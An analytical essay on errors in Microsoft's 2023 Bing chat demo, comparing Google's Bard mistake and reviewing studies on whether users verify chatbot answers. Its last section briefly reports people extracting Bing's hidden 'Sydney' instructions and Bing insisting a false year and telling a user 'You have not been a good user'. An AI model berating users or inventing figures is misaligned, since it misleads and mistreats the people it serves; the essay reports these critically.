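Google's mistake became public first. Its promotional material for Bard, its rival chatbot, included an answer that falsely credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took those in 2004. Gordon instead says Bard claimed the Webb telescope was the first to discover such a planet, and dates the first discovery to 2004, but astronomers had discovered such planets in the 1990s.

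Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost around $100 billion in market value as its shares fell 8% after Reuters reported the error. Microsoft's shares were essentially flat on the day after Brereton's post, according to Kelly.

Google dominated search and had far more to lose there than Microsoft, which had a small search business with room to grow and had just announced a product meant to take some of Google's. Investors may have sold Alphabet shares because the Bard launch suggested that Google was unprepared, with the telescope error as the most quotable evidence. Share prices don't measure the seriousness of an error, so the sell-off doesn't show that investors punished Google for one error and forgave Microsoft for many.

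Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, noticed the unequal treatment before Brereton did. On 8 February, he wrote in *Oops! How Google bombed, while doing pretty much exactly the same thing* (Marcus, 2023) that "one demo was presented as a revolution, the other as a disaster", although the two companies had shown similar technology with similar flaws within a day of each other. He didn't know about the Gap figures. His examples came from journalists' early trials of Bing. In one, Bing was asked how many eggs a dollar buys at 24 cents a dozen, and it answered 100 instead of 50. Marcus declined to rank the products because neither company had submitted its chatbot to a full scientific review.

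Brereton similarly objected to the story that Google was rushing to catch up with Bing and making mistakes, when Bing had made "even worse mistakes" in its own demo. He was right that Bing made more errors and that they were more harmful for an investor. His conclusion that Bing was "no better than Google's Bard" was less well supported, because he was comparing a long demonstration with a single known error by Bard, and he acknowledged that information about both was limited.

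### Was competition the reason?

Microsoft was open about the rivalry. "A new race starts today", Nadella said at the launch, as quoted in Technophiles' *Microsoft Taps ChatGPT to Boost Bing—and Beat Google*. He told The Verge he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance", according to Fortune (2023).

Microsoft was just as public about the financial motive. On launch day, Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for Windows, devices and search, told investors on Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023) that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that a company with a small share could keep experimenting and "innovate at a great pace".

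The New York Times, drawing on internal documents and 15 current and former employees, found signs that the race affected how both companies handled risk. Five of the employees said Microsoft had not consistently enforced its guidelines on responsible AI. The most quoted evidence is an email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, who called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about problems the company could fix later. But Schillace wrote it in March 2023, the month after the demo, so it shows what one executive thought once the race was under way and can't have influenced the preparations for the launch.

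Other parts of the story began before ChatGPT intensified the race. Nadella had pushed every product team to adopt AI after deciding in summer 2022 that the technology was ready. In October, a month before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team, and Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023. Crampton said that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics. These events are consistent with Microsoft wanting to move fast, but the simpler explanation that it panicked over Google doesn't fit them.

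The order of the announcements doesn't fit the idea that Microsoft was racing Google either. Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. A report in the AI Incident Database describes this as an attempt to get ahead of Microsoft, which would mean Google was reacting to Microsoft's timetable. Google employees called the Bard announcement "rushed" and "botched".

The evidence that competition weakened a particular check is also stronger for Google than for Microsoft. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms. In March, according to The New York Times, two Google reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard, and their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their assessment. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether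 an experiment went ahead, and that she had added further risks to the document. Her account is disputed, but there was a review, and it is known to have been changed. No comparable record has come to light for Microsoft's demo.

Competition can explain why Microsoft released an unreliable product in February instead of working on it longer. It doesn't explain the unchecked table well, because comparing a few figures with two press releases would not have delayed the launch. Competition also gave Microsoft a reason to check, since an error on stage could have helped Google. A tight schedule may have meant that nobody was assigned to read the answers, but no one involved has said so. Overconfidence in Bing would explain the lapse equally well.

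### Did the warnings change?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies now check their demos more carefully, because an error-free demo looks the same whether someone checked it or the model happened to be right. Changes in tone and in written warnings are easier to track. Nadella later described his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

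A year after the demo, Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing* (2024) repeated the company's caution about earnings almost word for word, still citing "early evaluations". Microsoft had removed the next sentence of the 2023 version, in which it promised to keep exploring ways to reduce ungrounded content. It had also extended the task that went wrong on stage by letting users upload files for Copilot to interpret and use in calculations. The caution was still needed in February 2025, when the BBC published its first test of AI assistants. The test found errors, including misquoted statistics, in answers from Copilot and its rivals, according to the OECD's *Inaccurate AI News Summaries Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2025).

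## Why did nobody notice for six days, and do people trust fluent answers?

Brereton's post criticised the audience as well as Microsoft. In the copy held by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that Bing had got answers wrong in its demo but "no one noticed", and that everyone had joined the hype instead. Two days later, Gordon suggested in Fortune that employees and users both seem to trust chatbots' well-written answers, so mistakes at a public event might go unnoticed for days. That is plausible, but the delay alone can't confirm it, because there are other possible causes.

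### Did really no one notice?

The earliest known checks of the demo are Brereton's and the Singapore group's, both published on 13 February. An earlier one may exist, and someone may have spotted a mistake without writing about it.

People had questioned Bing's accuracy in print before Brereton's post. On 8 February, Marcus published Bing's wrong answer about the price of eggs, but it came from a journalist's own trial of Bing, not the demo. Nick Jarman, a reader of the blog Pixel Envy, found another error by trying a prompt that Microsoft suggested on the new Bing's homepage. Bing wrote a pop music quiz that asked which artist had released three albums and answered Dua Lipa, although the albums are by three different singers. Pixel Envy's *Bing Also Flubs Its Demos* reported his discovery together with Brereton's, so it didn't appear in print before Brereton's post. As far as is known,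 then, Brereton was right that nobody had noticed the demo's errors.

His complaint about hype is harder to assess. Oreskovic, who attended the launch for Fortune, found the technology "very cool and impressive" but some of its answers "a bit gimmicky", and thought both companies' announcements that week seemed hasty. His criticisms were about usefulness. He objected that Bing, when asked for Ethiopian restaurants in New Orleans, wrote two paragraphs about Ethiopian food before naming any. It then listed two restaurants with their opening hours, but he didn't say whether the hours were right. He praised a travel itinerary because its parts fitted together in order. One article isn't enough to judge the tone of the coverage, but it shows that a reporter could be sceptical of Bing without checking its facts.

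### Reasons other than fluency

Reporters had little time. Oreskovic's article appeared before dawn the day after the event, and the event day had included briefings on finance and responsible AI as well as hands-on trials. Reporters and analysts repeatedly asked how much an AI answer cost Microsoft. Deadlines can explain why nobody opened Gap's earnings release on the first day, but not why the errors went unnoticed for five more days.

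Most of the million people who joined the waiting list in the first 48 hours couldn't try Bing yet. Willison wrote on 15 February that people had started to get access that week, and CNN ran its tests the same week. Anyone could check the recorded demo without access, but people who had seen Bing make mistakes in their own searches had more reason to go back to it.

Checking the demo was also harder than it looks in hindsight, because it required a second document and, for the margins, some knowledge of accounting. Gordon and CNBC already knew the demo contained errors when they repeated the check, yet each took a Lululemon figure from the wrong column. Brereton himself was wrong about the vacuum's cord. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the delay, because Bing's inventory figure for Gap was more than a billion dollars too low and anyone could have compared it with the release.

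The Bard error is the best evidence against fluency as the main cause. Bard's answer was fluent too, yet its mistake was public within two days of Google's announcement. If fluency were enough to hide an error, Bard's should have lasted about as long as Bing's. How easily someone could check the claim explains the difference better. Bard's error was a single claim about a famous telescope, which an astronomer could recognise as false from memory, whereas hardly anyone could do the same for Gap's inventory.

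Gordon's inference about employees has even less support, since nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its staff read the answers closely before the event.

### What approval ratings measure

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". The company did not say how many people or answers the figure was based on.

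The figure measures satisfaction. Someone who asked for the key takeaways from Gap's results could have approved of the tidy list they got without opening the release. People usually ask a search engine about things they don't know, so they are poor judges of whether the answer is true. Microsoft also reported that testers gave "good marks" to the citations because they made fact-checking easier, but it did not say how many testers had followed one.

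In the Stanford audit, reviewers rated how far they agreed that each answer was helpful and informative before looking at its sources. The average rating was 4.50 out of 5, although the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in the same answers.

Liu and colleagues also reported a correlation of −0.96 between perceived usefulness and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements. A correlation of −1 would mean that one measure falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises. The paper doesn't state how many data points lie behind the number, but the averages for the four products reproduce it:

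| Product | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% |

The correlation is based on only four points, and their usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3. Without Bing, the correlation for the other three is about −0.78, which could easily be chance.

A correlation between products is also weak evidence about individual answers. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) quotes Nelson Liu, the audit's lead author, as saying that the most convincing statements are "the ones we should be most suspicious of". The audit's four averages may support that claim about products, but they can't support it about individual statements.

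Liu and colleagues think the copying that gave Bing its high precision also made it less useful, because some of the copied text was irrelevant. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing copied passages about biological evolution and cited them accurately, but the answer was not much use. Their own explanation doesn't involve readers being fooled by good prose.

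### Do people catch wrong answers?

Experiments can test this directly, because researchers can decide when the answer is wrong. Microsoft's research division ran one within months of the launch. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people in the United States to choose between pairs of sport utility vehicles. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. They randomly gave each person either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

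On four routine comparisons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the group using the language model took roughly half as long. The researchers chose the fifth comparison because the model tended to get it wrong. It often gave a Toyota's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the space with the seats down. Bing made the same kind of error with Gap's gross margin, giving a real number the wrong label. On the fifth comparison, only 47% of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

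Of the 51 people using the model, 23 made a single query, got a wrong answer and accepted it. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked for it again, although the tool allowed ten queries per task. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

The experiment gave each person only one kind of search, while real users can switch between them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants switch. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search, and participants could use any other source they liked. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

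Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended more on their habits than on the answers. Eighty-two participants consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Participants were no more likely to open a non-AI page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who said they trusted chatbots checked less, and those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot checked more.

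Yazan and colleagues also found that participants often rejected correct answers when they thought a question was beyond the chatbot. Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict better accuracy, although consulting another AI tool did. The web pages may not have helped because the researchers chose questions on which search results conflict, and used the most common misleading result as the chatbot's wrong answer. Checking Gap's inventory against Gap's own release would have been far more useful.

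### How often do people follow the links?

Outside such experiments, people check much less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the United States and found that users clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, found that ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but participants hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

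Not clicking on a source doesn't prove that a reader trusts the answer, since many searches are trivial and the reader may already know enough to judge it. Liu told Stanford HAI that he almost never checks the sources cited in Wikipedia because he has come to trust it. The participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment had a question to answer, a small payment and a search button, so it is not surprising that they checked more than people browsing at home.

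The low click rates weaken one defence of the new Bing. Microsoft relied on citations to let users catch errors, but users have to open the cited sources for that to work.

### Do links make people too trusting?

Citations may make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested this with 4,927 people in the United States in March and April 2024. Participants read answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Everyone read the same text, taken from Google's AI answers, but the researchers varied how they presented it.

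Li and Aral found that adding reference links raised trust by 0.091 points. In some answers they replaced a good link with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no measurable difference to trust. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones.

The effect is small, less than a tenth of a point. In the same experiment, labelling text as AI-generated did not make people trust it more, and may have made them trust it a little less. Participants trusted the text 0.043 points more when the researchers presented it as an ordinary search result, though this difference was no longer significant under a stricter statistical test. They were also more willing to share the text with a friend when it was presented that way, and that difference remained significant under the stricter test.

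*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, that clickable sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. The model's explanations increased reliance on both wrong and correct answers, unless the explanations contained inconsistencies. Li and Aral measured how far people trusted an answer, while this experiment measured whether they relied on it. A source can help people make that decision if they read it and it contains the relevant fact, but a link they don't open can only reassure them.

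Warnings attached to particular numbers seem to work better than general ones. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues used red to highlight measurements that the model had assigned a low probability. On the comparison where the model tended to err, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked high-probability numbers in green. Many made a second query after seeing a number highlighted in red.

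Even so, more than four in ten chose wrongly, and the researchers had set up the task so that the errors would have low probabilities. If a model assigned a high probability to a false number, the highlighting would make that number look reliable. Li and Aral found that similar highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, even when it marked some statements as well supported. A company that wants people to like its search engine therefore has a reason not to use such highlighting.

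### Is fluency the cause?

These experiments show that people often accept wrong answers from a language model, but not that fluency is the reason, because none of them compared a fluent answer with a clumsy one. Speed, convenience or earlier good experiences could also be the reason. In the 2023 car experiment, for example, the model had just been right on four routine comparisons.

The closest experiment, by Yazan and colleagues, tested tone. Half of the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, while the other half used a neutral chatbot that gave the same information. The first group agreed with wrong answers more often but was not significantly less accurate, perhaps because people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer often picked another wrong option. Style can therefore affect agreement, but the experiment did not test the effect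 of fluency, since both chatbots wrote fluently.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, come closer to Gordon's claim. They had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed but wrong answers. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so they can't separate the effect of good writing from the effects of fatigue or harder material.

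The simpler explanation for why the demo's errors went unnoticed for six days is that people rarely check an answer without a particular reason. Brereton checked because he was comparing Bing with Bard. Fluency may have made the audience less suspicious, but the evidence doesn't show that people would have caught the errors sooner without it.

### From the demo to Sydney

The errors did not hold attention for long. Willison covered them briefly in his post of 15 February 2023 and spent most of it on Bing's strange and hostile conversations. In one, a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet, insisted that the year was 2022, and eventually told them, "You have not been a good user."

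People had also got the chatbot to reveal its instructions, which included its internal code name, Sydney. One instruction in the leaked text was to use "only facts from the search results" when those results didn't fully answer a question. Willison thought the document was probably genuine because several people had extracted much the same text. If so, the Gap summary broke one of the chatbot's rules, but the name and the threats got more attention.

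Attention had begun to shift to Sydney before Brereton published. The timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) includes a 10 February Ars Technica report on the leaked instructions, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose's 16 February account of an unsettling conversation, and a Futurism story the next day about Bing's "unhinged rage". It covers Brereton's post and the demo errors only indirectly, through Willison's own 2023 post. This is only weak evidence that people had forgotten them, because Willison compiled the timeline for a discussion of manipulative AI.

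Microsoft's priorities were similar. In its review of the first week, the company wrote one sentence about numbers from financial reports and several paragraphs about chat, including why conversations of 15 or more questions could go wrong.

The Sydney conversations were also much easier to judge. Anyone reading a screenshot in February 2023 could see that Bing had the year wrong and that its replies about it were rude, but to find the errors in the Gap summary, a reader had to look up the earnings release and compare the two.
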